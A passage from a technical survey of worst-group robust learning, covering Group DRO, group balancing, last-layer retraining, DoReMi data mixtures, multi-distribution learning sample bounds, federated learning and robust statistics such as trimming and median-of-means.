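Zhai and colleagues also prove a version for squared error and fully connected networks wide enough to behave almost like linear models during training. A weak penalty on the parameters doesn't help, because if the training loss can still fall below $\varepsilon$, the network's predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM only by an amount of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. They illustrate this with a linear model trained on six images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, ERM, group weighting and Group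 DRO all converged to the same parameters. With a coefficient of 10, they converged to different parameters, but none of them fitted the training data any more.

The theorems assume a linear or extremely wide model, long training, a small learning rate and weights that settle at positive values. Early stopping breaks the assumption of long training, which is consistent with the gains in the table. Zhai and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a general solution, because earlier benchmarks on real applications showed little improvement over ERM even when it was used. They suggest more data, better pretraining, or loss functions that require larger margins for small groups.

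### Balancing the groups

One can also sample every group equally often instead of adapting the weights during training. Sagawa and colleagues tuned both this method and Group DRO. Equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

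As with Pareto-efficient models, suitable fixed weights exist when the losses are convex, but finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, they may not exist. Suppose only three models are available, with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two groups. Group DRO picks the third. But for any fixed weights that sum to 1, one of the first two has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so minimising the weighted loss never selects the third.

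Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments and the attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. They also tested subsampling, which discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. This leaves 224 images in Waterbirds and 9,126 sentence pairs in MultiNLI, less than 5% of the data in each case. The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

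| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

MultiNLI is the only dataset on which the three methods that use group labels differ significantly. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suspect this is because few of its sentences contain the misleading words, so a classifier has to learn other features anyway. If so, balancing discards a lot of data to fix a mild problem.

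Subsampling took 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for Group DRO. Subsampling also depended much less on regularisation. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weakly regularised models, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points with subsampling, 12 with equal sampling and 10.3 with Group DRO. The argument about reweighting explains the difference, because a network must eventually fit an example with a small weight but not one that subsampling has removed.

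ERM did far better here than in the original experiments, partly because its settings were also chosen by worst-group accuracy. Choosing them this way requires group labels on the validation data. Choosing models by average validation accuracy instead reduced worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer who can label the groups of only a few examples should probably start with the validation data.

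### Retraining the last layer

A network trained with ERM may already have learned the features it needs to classify the worst group well. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM and tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the original images. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

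Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the ERM network except for its last layer. It fits a new last layer on a small set in which all groups have the same size, which amounts to logistic regression on the network's features. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments, compared with published Group DRO figures of 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%. Group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set, whereas deep feature reweighting used only the validation set's group labels.

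Later work had found that retraining the last layer can help even without balanced groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their experiments did not support their first hypothesis, that features behave differently on data the network has not seen. Retraining gave no improvement over ERM when the held-out set had the same mix of groups as the training set. The methods that seemed to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples that were hard for the ERM model.

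Retraining the last layer does not remove the irrelevant features from the network. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical and other data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Broader and more recent benchmarks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, including chest X-rays and clinical notes. They distinguished four problems: misleading correlations, rare attributes, rare classes and attributes absent from the training data. Existing algorithms helped with only some of these. Selecting models by their worst-class accuracy worked surprisingly well without any group labels. Raising worst-group accuracy could also lower other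 measures, such as the worst precision, so the model with the highest worst-group accuracy may not be the best one to use.

Recent results do not settle whether Group DRO or last-layer retraining is better. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO generally corrected models more strongly, probably because it can change every layer, but took longer to converge. Most of its training sets had only 800 examples. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) applied Group DRO to the last layer alone and obtained worst-group accuracies of 65.4% on Waterbirds and 75.7% on CelebA, far below the published figures. This is not a failed replication, because the features came from a deliberately simple training set-up and the evaluation data differed, but it suggests that feature quality matters a great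 deal.

Newer papers continue to report improvements on the same datasets. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) regularises the network's internal representations and reports higher worst-group accuracy than Group DRO and deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets. All the methods in that comparison used group labels to select the final model.

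Group DRO also assumes that the examples within each group will stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) drops this assumption and tests the methods on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA in which the minority groups themselves shift.

### Choosing the data mixture for a language model

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss cannot reach zero because text is partly unpredictable, so the weights on different kinds of text still affect what the model learns. Developers usually set these weights by intuition or by training many models and comparing them.

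Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used Group DRO to choose the weights, with sources such as Wikipedia, books and web pages as the groups. Some text is simply harder to predict, so DoReMi uses the excess loss over a reference model, much as minimax regret uses the excess over the best attainable risk. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 on chat logs and 1.5 on code, while the reference model has 2.9 and 1.0. Chat logs have the larger loss, but code has the larger excess. DoReMi has three steps:

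1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with Group DRO on the excess losses. Record the average weight of each source over the whole run.
3. Train the large model in the ordinary way on data sampled with these average weights.

The robust model from step 2 is discarded. When the small models had 280 million parameters and the large one had 8 billion, the first two steps took 8% as much compute as the third.

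On The Pile, a collection of 22 text sources, DoReMi raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut the share of arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. The model trained on this new mixture averaged 6.5 percentage points higher accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks than the model trained on the default mixture, and it matched that model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. The largest loss on any source fell from 1.71 to 1.46, and the average loss fell from 1.64 to 1.40. The loss fell even on sources that DoReMi had given less weight. Xie and colleagues suggest that the easiest and hardest sources need few examples, and that what the model learns from the other sources carries over to them.

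The advantage was smaller on the GLaM dataset, which has eight sources. After one round, DoReMi only matched a baseline that sampled equally from every source. Xie and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the new weights as the starting mixture, and the resulting weights performed as well as those other researchers had tuned on the evaluation tasks. Equal sampling requires no extra computation, so it is a more demanding baseline than a collection's default proportions.

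The weights also depended on the proxy. Those from a proxy with 1 billion parameters favoured a different collection of web text, and the resulting 8-billion-parameter model had a largest loss of 1.58 instead of 1.46. The larger proxy had a higher loss than an ordinary model of its size on all 22 sources, but an ordinary model of that size trained with the proxy's weights beat the baseline on 19 of them. Xie and colleagues suspect that multiplying the losses by weights, as Group DRO does, works less well at scale than sampling the data in the right proportions.

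### Learning from people who disagree

Developers also train language models on human preferences. In direct preference optimisation, the data are pairs of responses to a prompt, of which a person preferred one. The model $\pi$ starts as a copy of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the loss for a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$ is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

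Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ turns the difference into a probability that the person prefers $y_w$, and $\beta$ is a constant.

Suppose 90% of people prefer the first of two responses and 10% prefer the second. The average loss is smallest when the model gives the first a 90% probability of being preferred. The majority's loss is then 0.11 and the minority's is 2.30. Minimising the larger of the two losses instead gives a probability of 50% and the same loss of 0.69 for both groups, but the model no longer ranks either response above the other.

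*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this stalemate by adding the person's group to the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently. The groups then compete for the model's limited capacity to learn. The training algorithm is close to Group DRO, but it draws groups in proportion to their size and scales up the updates for small groups to compensate.

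They tested the method on a survey of opinions on politics, religion, technology and other topics, with respondents from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The number of questions per country ranged from 309 for China to 712 for Japan. They first trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, for one pass to give each country's most popular answer. They then formed preference pairs from the most popular answer and a randomly chosen other one, and trained the model with either the average or the worst-group objective. Both versions used a squared loss instead of the logarithmic one to reduce overfitting.

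Over five runs, the worst-group objective gave a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-off country and narrowed the gap between countries. It did so by moving weight to the second and fifth groups, on which the model was already weakest before preference training. If the numbering follows the list of countries, these are Egypt and Japan, which have two of the three largest datasets, so giving more weight to small groups would not have favoured them.

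The experiment treats each country as having one opinion. A question that splits a country 51 to 49 produces the same preferred answer as a unanimous one, so the method keeps a country's preferences from being outweighed by those of other countries but does not protect minorities within it. Ramesh and colleagues also report that the method has no significant advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. Where the worst case matters less, they propose a compromise between the average and worst-group objectives, but leave open how to choose the balance.

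## Learning from several data sources with adaptive sampling

The neural-network experiments used fixed datasets, so a learner could give a small group more weight but could not get more examples from it. But hospitals that train a shared diagnostic model may be able to supply new records on request. The learner then has to choose which hospital to ask as well as which model to use.

### Collaborative learning

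*Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) studies $k$ players who want to learn the same underlying rule, each from their own data distribution. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every player gets a classifier with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. The task is realisable, meaning that some classifier in the class makes no mistakes on any source.

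The number of examples a single player needs depends on the VC dimension of the class, $d$, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three points in all eight ways, unless the points lie on one line. No set of four points allows all sixteen, so straight lines have VC dimension 3. In the realisable case, one player needs about $d/\varepsilon$ examples, which is 2,000 when $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Most sample counts in this section use these values and $k = 20$, and all of them ignore constants and logarithms unless stated otherwise.

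Pooling the data does not help much in the worst case. Suppose the learner runs ERM on a pool with equal amounts of data from each of the 20 sources. An average error of 0.05 could mean that the classifier is always wrong on one source and always right on the other 19. To guarantee an error of 0.05 on every source, the learner must reduce the pooled error to $0.05/20 = 0.0025$, which takes 40,000 examples, as many as training 20 separate classifiers.

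Blum and colleagues reduced this cost by testing the classifier on each source during training. In the personalised version of the problem, where each source may receive a different classifier, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. Train a classifier on an equal mixture of the remaining sources until its average error is at most $\varepsilon/2$.
2. Test it on a few examples from each of these sources.
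3. Assign it to the sources where its error is at most $\varepsilon$, and return to step 1 with the others.

Fewer than half of the remaining sources can have more than twice the average error, so each round removes at least half of the remaining sources. Five rounds are therefore enough for 20 sources, and the learner needs roughly five times as much training data as it would for one source, rather than 20 times as much. For $k$ sources, the factor grows like $\log k$, and Blum and colleagues proved that this growth is unavoidable.

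In the centralised version, all players must share one classifier. The original algorithm for this version needed a factor of $\log^2 k$, which Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018) reduced to $\log k$ in *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights*. Nguyễn and Zakynthinou (2018), in *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning*, also improved on the original algorithm and gave a first, rather weak guarantee for problems where no classifier is perfect.

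### When no model is perfect

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, named the general problem multi-distribution learning (MDL). Write $R_i(h)$ for the risk of model $h$ on source $i$, with losses between 0 and 1. The benchmark is the best worst-case risk in the class,

$$\mathrm{OPT} = \min_{h \in H} \max_{i} R_i(h),$$

and the learner has to find a model whose largest risk over the sources is at most $\mathrm{OPT} + \varepsilon$, using as few examples as possible.

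The target is the same as in Group DRO, but the learner now chooses which data source each new example comes from. This differs from active learning, where the learner usually picks individual unlabelled examples and asks for their labels (*Adaptive Data Collection for Robust Learning Across Multiple Distributions*, 2025).

The test-and-remove scheme cannot be applied directly. If a model has an error of 0.3 on some source, the learner cannot tell whether the model is poor or the source is hard, because it doesn't know OPT. Changing the shared model to reduce the error on one source may also increase the error on another. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, identify this trade-off as the main difficulty with infinite model classes. The difficulty largely disappears when each source can have its own model.

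### Two players with low regret

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao treat MDL as a game between a learner, who spreads weight over the models, and an adversary, who spreads weight over the sources. For a finite class $H$, the algorithm works like this:

1. Start with equal weights on all models and equal weights on all sources.
2. Draw one example from every source and keep these $k$ examples for the next $k$ steps.
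3. At each step, pick a source at random according to the adversary's current weights and draw one fresh example from it.
4. Multiply each model's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is its loss on the fresh example and $\eta$ is a step size. Rescale the weights to sum to 1.
5. Multiply each source's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is now the average loss of the current mix of models on the example kept from that source. Rescale these weights too.
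6. After $k$ steps, return to step 2.

The output is a randomised model. For each prediction, it picks one of the $T$ steps at random and then draws a model according to the learner's weights at that step.

The two players need different amounts of data. The learner compares many models on one mixture of sources, and a single example from the mixture gives an unbiased estimate of each model's loss. The adversary compares the $k$ sources with each other, so it needs an example from each. Those $k$ examples remain usable when the weights change, so the algorithm can keep them for $k$ steps. It therefore draws two examples per step on average, instead of the $k + 1$ it would need if both players used fresh examples at every step.

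The guarantee comes from bounding the players' regret. A player's regret in a repeated game is the difference between their average result and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The multiplicative updates in steps 4 and 5, known as Hedge, keep the regret over $N$ options to about $\sqrt{(\log N)/T}$ against any opponent.

Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the weights on models and sources at step $t$, and let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be their averages over the run. Write $R_q(p)$ for the expected risk when we draw the source from $q$ and the model from $p$. If both regrets are at most $\varepsilon/2$, then

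$$\max_i R_i(\bar p) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} R_{q_t}(p_t) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \;\le\; \min_{h \in H} R_{\bar q}(h) + \varepsilon \;\le\; \mathrm{OPT} + \varepsilon.$$

The first inequality holds because the adversary could not have done much better by putting all the weight on one source throughout. The second holds because the learner could not have done much better with one fixed model. The third holds because the model that attains OPT has risk at most OPT on every source, and therefore on any mixture of them.

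The whole procedure needs about $(\log |H| + k \log (k/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Learning from a single source takes about $(\log |H|)/\varepsilon^2$, so the other sources add to the number of examples instead of multiplying it. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao also proved a nearly matching lower bound.

They adapted the method to neural networks and fixed datasets by filling each training batch with examples from the groups in proportion to the adversary's weights. Group DRO instead draws equally from all groups and multiplies the losses by the weights. With the usual training settings, the adapted method's worst-group accuracy was 88.9% on CelebA and 86.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 41.7% and 76.9% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI with early stopping, however, its worst-group accuracy was 43.1%, compared with 77.7% for Group DRO. For given weights, the two methods have the same expected gradient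 up to a constant factor, so the gains presumably come from larger steps, less noisy gradients or different weights. The gains are consistent with Xie and colleagues' suspicion that sampling in the right proportions works better than multiplying losses.

### From finite classes to the VC dimension

The algorithm above keeps a separate weight for every model, which is impossible for an infinite class such as all linear classifiers. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao replaced the class with a finite set of representative models, but finding this set took about $d/\varepsilon$ examples from every source, which added a term of $dk/\varepsilon$ to the bound.

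Awasthi and colleagues removed that term with an algorithm that fits a new model by ERM at every step. However, it drew new data for every fit, and its bound grew like $1/\varepsilon^4$. They posed the remaining gap as an open problem in 2023. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) closed it up to logarithmic factors that December. Peng independently came very close to the same bound, but with an exponential-time algorithm.

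| Method | Order of the sample size | $d = 100$, $k = 20$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling, fixed in advance | $dk/\varepsilon^2$ | 800,000 |
| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2 + dk/\varepsilon$ | 88,000 |
| Awasthi and colleagues | $d/\varepsilon^4 + k/\varepsilon^2$ | 16,008,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ | 48,000 |

Learning from one source takes $d/\varepsilon^2$, or 40,000 examples, so the other 19 sources add only 8,000 examples. The third row's bound improves on the second row's only when there are more than about $1/\varepsilon^3$ sources, which is 8,000 here.

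Zhang and colleagues' algorithm also fits a model by ERM at every step, but it reuses its data. To estimate the risk of every model under the current weights, it needs about $q_i (d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples from source $i$, where $q_i$ is that source's weight. It draws more only when a source's weight reaches twice the level the existing data cover. The total number of examples therefore depends on the highest weight each source reaches. If the adversary could move all the weight to each source in turn, these peaks would add up to $k$ and the learner would need $k(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

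The central step of the proof shows that the sources' peak weights add up to no more than a power of a logarithm. The argument is fairly simple for sources whose weight rises from below one eighth to one quarter. This rise takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, because the learner keeps responding with models that do well on the heavily weighted sources. At most eight sources can have a weight of one eighth or more at the same time, and the whole run lasts only about $(\log k)/\varepsilon^2$ steps, so only about $\log k$ sources can reach one quarter. Smaller weights need a more careful argument that tracks several sources together.

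The figures in the table show how the bounds grow and are not suitable as data budgets. With the constants in the published algorithm, the example would require more than 20 trillion samples. Zhang and colleagues chose those constants to make the proof work and leave sharper logarithmic factors to later research.

### The price of a single deterministic model

A randomised model can have a lower worst-group expected loss than any single model in the class. An earlier example had three models with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two groups. Tossing a fair coin between the first two for each prediction gives an expected loss of 0.5 on both groups, whereas OPT is 0.6.

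But the guarantee holds only on average over the random draws of a model. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example in which source $i$ always produces the same input $x_i$, and model $h_i$ is wrong only on $x_i$. With 20 sources, drawing one of the 20 models at random for each prediction gives an expected error of 5% on every source. If the sources were hospitals and a single drawn model were installed at all of them, its error would be 100% at one hospital.

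A majority vote of the models is one way to obtain a deterministic classifier. It makes no mistakes in this example, because 19 of the 20 models are right on every input. In general, whenever the vote is wrong, at least half the weight is on wrong models, so its error is at most twice the expected error of the randomised model. This gives a bound of about $2\,\mathrm{OPT} + \varepsilon$, which is good enough when OPT is close to zero but is above 0.6 when OPT is 0.3.

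A user might insist on one model from the original class, for example because a single linear rule is easier to inspect than a vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with this restriction, some problems require on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.01 and $d$ meets a mild condition, so adaptive sampling loses its advantage on those problems.

This lower bound doesn't apply to a vote or another combination of models, because these lie outside the class, but Larsen and colleagues found a computational obstacle. Their construction starts with $n$ inputs and a list of subsets of them. Each subset gets two sources, one that labels all its inputs positive and another that labels them all negative. A classifier has an error of one half on both sources only if it labels exactly half of the subset positive. Labelling each input by a coin toss achieves this in expectation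 for every subset at once. Finding a fixed labelling that does so, or even telling whether one exists, is NP-hard. So no efficient method can produce a near-optimal deterministic classifier in general, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems quickly. This remains true even if the learner knows all the distributions exactly and can run ERM efficiently.

The construction relies on sources that label the same input differently. If an input's label has the same distribution in every source, Larsen and colleagues can remove the randomness efficiently. For each possible input, their method draws one model and fixes its answer. Across many inputs, good and bad draws roughly cancel on every source. An unlucky draw on a very common input could still raise the error, so the method uses about $k/\varepsilon^2$ more examples, or 8,000 in the running example, to identify such inputs and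 treat them separately. The proof assumes a finite set of possible inputs, which holds for any data a computer can store.

Larsen and colleagues left open whether a slower algorithm could, in general, produce a near-optimal deterministic classifier from about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Results on related problems are mixed. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that deterministic predictors need no more data than randomised ones for multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies within many overlapping groups. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) proves that deterministic predictors do need more data for a weaker requirement, under which predictions must be calibrated only over the whole population and their errors must be uncorrelated with a list of test functions.

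### Fewer rounds of sampling

Adaptive sampling can be slow. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm may make on the order of $(\log k)/\varepsilon^2$ requests, one after another, and a hospital may take weeks to answer a request for labelled scans. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) studies how much data a learner needs if it can make only a few rounds of requests, each of which may cover all the sources.

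Their lower bound for the realisable case uses sources of very different difficulty. Suppose that 89 of 100 sources require 100 examples each, ten require 1,000 each and one requires 10,000. The learner does not know which sources are harder, and can identify one only by finding that the examples drawn from it so far are not enough.

With three rounds, the learner draws 100 examples from every source, then 1,000 from each of the 11 that need more, and finally 10,000 from the hardest, for a total of 31,000. With two rounds, it has to skip a stage. It can draw 1,000 from every source and then 10,000 from the hardest, for a total of 110,000, or draw 100 from every source and then 10,000 from each of the remaining 11, for a total of 120,000. With a single round, it needs 10,000 from every source, or a million in total.

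In general, using $r$ rounds multiplies the $d/\varepsilon$ term in the number of examples needed by a power of $k$ whose exponent shrinks like $1/r$. The first few rounds therefore give most of the benefit. For $d = 100$, $k = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, learning takes 40,000 examples with one round, about 9,300 with three, and 2,400 with about $\log k$.

When no model is perfect, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao reach the near-optimal sample size of $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ in about $\sqrt{k}$ rounds, with only a logarithmic dependence on $\varepsilon$. Their algorithm follows Zhang and colleagues' but draws more data than it immediately needs, and requests more only when the weights have moved too far for the existing data to give reliable estimates. They also showed that methods of this general type cannot do much better when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/k$, because the number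 of rounds must grow like a power of $k$. It is an open question whether a different kind of algorithm could keep the number of rounds logarithmic in $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

### When data stay with their owners

Federated learning normally minimises a weighted average of the participants' losses, with weights that usually reflect how much data each one has. In 2019, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh proposed agnostic federated learning for cases where future users may come from the sources in different proportions. The learner minimises the largest expected loss over all mixtures of the sources. Since the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its sources, the worst mixture is always the worst source alone, which makes the objective the same as in MDL.

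Mohri and colleagues assume that the learner fixes the number of examples from each source in advance. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao showed that sampling on demand can reduce the required data by a factor of up to $k$. This helps only if the owners can produce new examples. If each owner holds a fixed archive, Awasthi and colleagues note that the lower bound of order $dk/\varepsilon^2$ applies again. Exchanges between the participants also take time and bandwidth, which may be scarcer than data, so *Communication-Aware Collaborative Learning* (2020) studies how much they must communicate.

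Minimising the worst source's loss lets a single unusual device determine the model. A softer alternative, q-fair federated learning (the q-FFL of the earlier vehicle experiment), minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\, R_i(h)^{q+1}, \qquad q \ge 0,$$

where $p_i$ is the weight of source $i$ in the ordinary average. At $q = 0$ this is the average itself, and as $q$ grows the source with the largest risk increasingly decides the ranking. The gradient gives source $i$ a weight proportional to $p_i R_i^q$, so at $q = 1$ a source with twice the risk gets twice the weight.

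In the section on fairness, model A had group risks of 0.10 and 0.50, and model B had 0.18 and 0.20. A was better on the ordinary average. At $q = 1$, A scores 0.0340 and B scores 0.0332, so B is now slightly better.

Tilting the sources' average losses has a similar purpose. However, doubling every loss can change the tilted ranking, while the q-fair ranking stays the same. Adding a constant to every loss can change only the q-fair ranking.

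### What one shared model cannot do

Suppose two hospitals see the same kinds of scans but follow different guidelines, and so give opposite labels to the 40% of scans that are borderline. A classifier that sees only the scan is wrong at one of the hospitals on every borderline scan. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.4, so the larger is at least 0.2. An MDL algorithm can meet its guarantee of $\mathrm{OPT} + \varepsilon$ here and still serve both hospitals badly, because the disagreement is part of OPT, which more data will not reduce. The learner could instead use the hospital's identity as an input, much as Ramesh and colleagues added each person's group to the prompt.

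A source whose outcomes are hard to predict can also dominate the worst case, as in the example that motivated minimax regret. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) shows that the shared model's probabilities may be more reliable for some sources than for others.

Separate models avoid the conflict but lose some of the benefit of sharing data. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) cites a result by Deng and Qiao for sources that fall into $m$ types, each with its own nearly perfect classifier. If the learner does not know the types, it needs about $(md + k)/\varepsilon$ examples. In the running example this is 2,400 for one type, 6,400 for three and 40,400 if all 20 sources differ, in which case collaboration saves no examples.

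Hanashiro and colleagues themselves studied sources that agree on the best classifier but have noisy labels. With one source and a fixed noise rate such as 25%, a learner still needs only about $d/\varepsilon$ examples. With $k$ sources it needs about

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} + k \min\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\, \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right\},$$

even if it may give each source its own classifier. That is 10,000 examples in the running example, compared with 2,400 without noise.

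The learner needs the extra examples to check the classifier on each source. If 25% of the labels are wrong, even the best classifier disagrees with 25% of them. Telling an error rate of 25% from one of 30% takes on the order of $1/0.05^2 = 400$ examples, and the learner has to do this for all 20 sources. Without noise, it only has to tell 0% from 5%, which takes about 20 examples per source. With noisy labels and a simple class, say $d = 10$, checking takes so many examples that the learner may as well train a separate classifier for each source.

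All these methods assume that the learner knows which source it must perform well on. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) considers a collection of sources where one matches the target distribution and all the others follow a different one. If the learner has no data from the target and does not know which source matches the target, even unlimited data from every source cannot, in general, make up for the missing information.

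## Down-weighting large losses when data may be corrupted

Most of the objectives so far give more weight to large losses, or to the groups and sources that have them. If a large loss comes from an error in the data, the learner should do the opposite. Robust statistics, a field that took shape around 1960, offers methods that give large losses less weight than the mean does, or none.

### One bad record

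In the ten-loss example, suppose somebody replaces the tenth record, so that model A's loss on it is $x$ while model B's is still 2.2. A's other nine losses are all 1, so its mean is $0.9 + x/10$, which grows without limit as $x$ does. ERM switches from A to B once $x$ exceeds 13.

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of the sample that an adversary must corrupt to make the estimate arbitrarily bad. For the mean of $n$ observations it is $1/n$, as Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*. Even in a sample of a million records, an adversary can shift the mean by any amount by making one record large enough. For the median, the breakdown point is about one half.

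Fitted models can be just as sensitive to corrupted data. In *Robust Statistical learning with Lipschitz and convex loss functions*, Chinot, Lecué and Lerasle (2018) ran logistic regression on 1,000 examples with 50 features. A single corrupted example strongly affected the standard method, while a version based on medians still performed well with 5% of the data corrupted.

### Heavy tails and contamination

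A huge loss may also come from uncorrupted data. In *Excess risk bounds in robust empirical risk minimization*, Mathieu and Minsker (2021) distinguish heavy tails, which describe natural variation in the data, from adversarial contamination, a convenient model for outliers of unknown origin.

When losses are heavy-tailed, the large ones are part of the expected risk, and the sample mean converges to that risk as the sample grows, though it may be far off on an unlucky sample. Contamination makes the sample mean converge to the wrong value. If 10% of A's losses are planted 11s and the rest are 1, its sample mean converges to 2.0, although its risk on clean data is 1.0. Blanchet and colleagues describe the best achievable error as the larger of the usual finite-sample error and a term that depends on the fraction of corrupted data and does not shrink as the sample grows.

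What the adversary knows also matters. In Peter Huber's 1964 model, the sample comes from a mixture $(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon H$, where $H$ is any distribution. This adversary is oblivious, meaning that it corrupts the distribution before sampling. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022) contrasts it with an adaptive adversary, who sees the clean sample before corrupting it. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) proves that if a class of distributions is learnable from clean data, it remains learnable when an oblivious adversary adds points, but not always when an adaptive one does.

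### Trimming

The simplest remedy is to drop the largest losses before averaging. Without the largest of their ten losses, A averages 1.0 and B averages 2.2. For a fixed model, dropping the $m$ largest losses protects against $m$ planted ones, because none of the remaining losses can exceed the largest genuine loss. If $m+1$ losses are planted, they can make the average arbitrarily large.

To train a model this way, the learner can alternate between two steps:

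1. Compute every example's loss under the current model and set aside the largest fraction $\varepsilon$.
2. Refit the model to the other examples, and return to step 1.

Neither step can raise the average of the retained losses. But trimming is generally not convex, so the procedure may settle on a poor model. If the first model fits the corrupted examples well, the genuine examples have the large losses and the learner discards them instead. Lee and colleagues describe Han and colleagues' variant for noisy labels, which trains two networks at once. Each network selects the examples on which its loss is smallest and passes them to the other for training.

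Trimming a fixed fraction of clean data changes the target. If 10% of genuine cases are hard, A's trimmed mean stays near 1.0 however large the sample, while its expected risk is 2.0. Removing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves its mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$. For A this is $3 \times \frac{1}{3} = 1.0$, so A reaches the bound. If trimming removes exactly the corrupted losses, the target is still the expected risk on clean data.

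No estimator that uses only the losses can avoid this kind of error. When a tenth of A's losses are 11, A's risk on clean data is 2.0 if those losses are genuine and 1.0 if they are planted, so any estimate is off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases.

### Median-of-means

Median-of-means splits the sample into $k$ equal-sized blocks, averages the losses within each block and takes the median of those averages. With five blocks of two, four of A's block averages are 1 and the other is 6, so A scores 1.0. B scores 2.2.

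The method gives the sharper bound for heavy-tailed losses that the first section mentioned:

1. Each block has $n/k$ examples, so by Chebyshev's inequality its average is within $2\sigma\sqrt{k/n}$ of the expected risk with probability at least 3/4.
2. The median can be further off only if at least half the blocks are.
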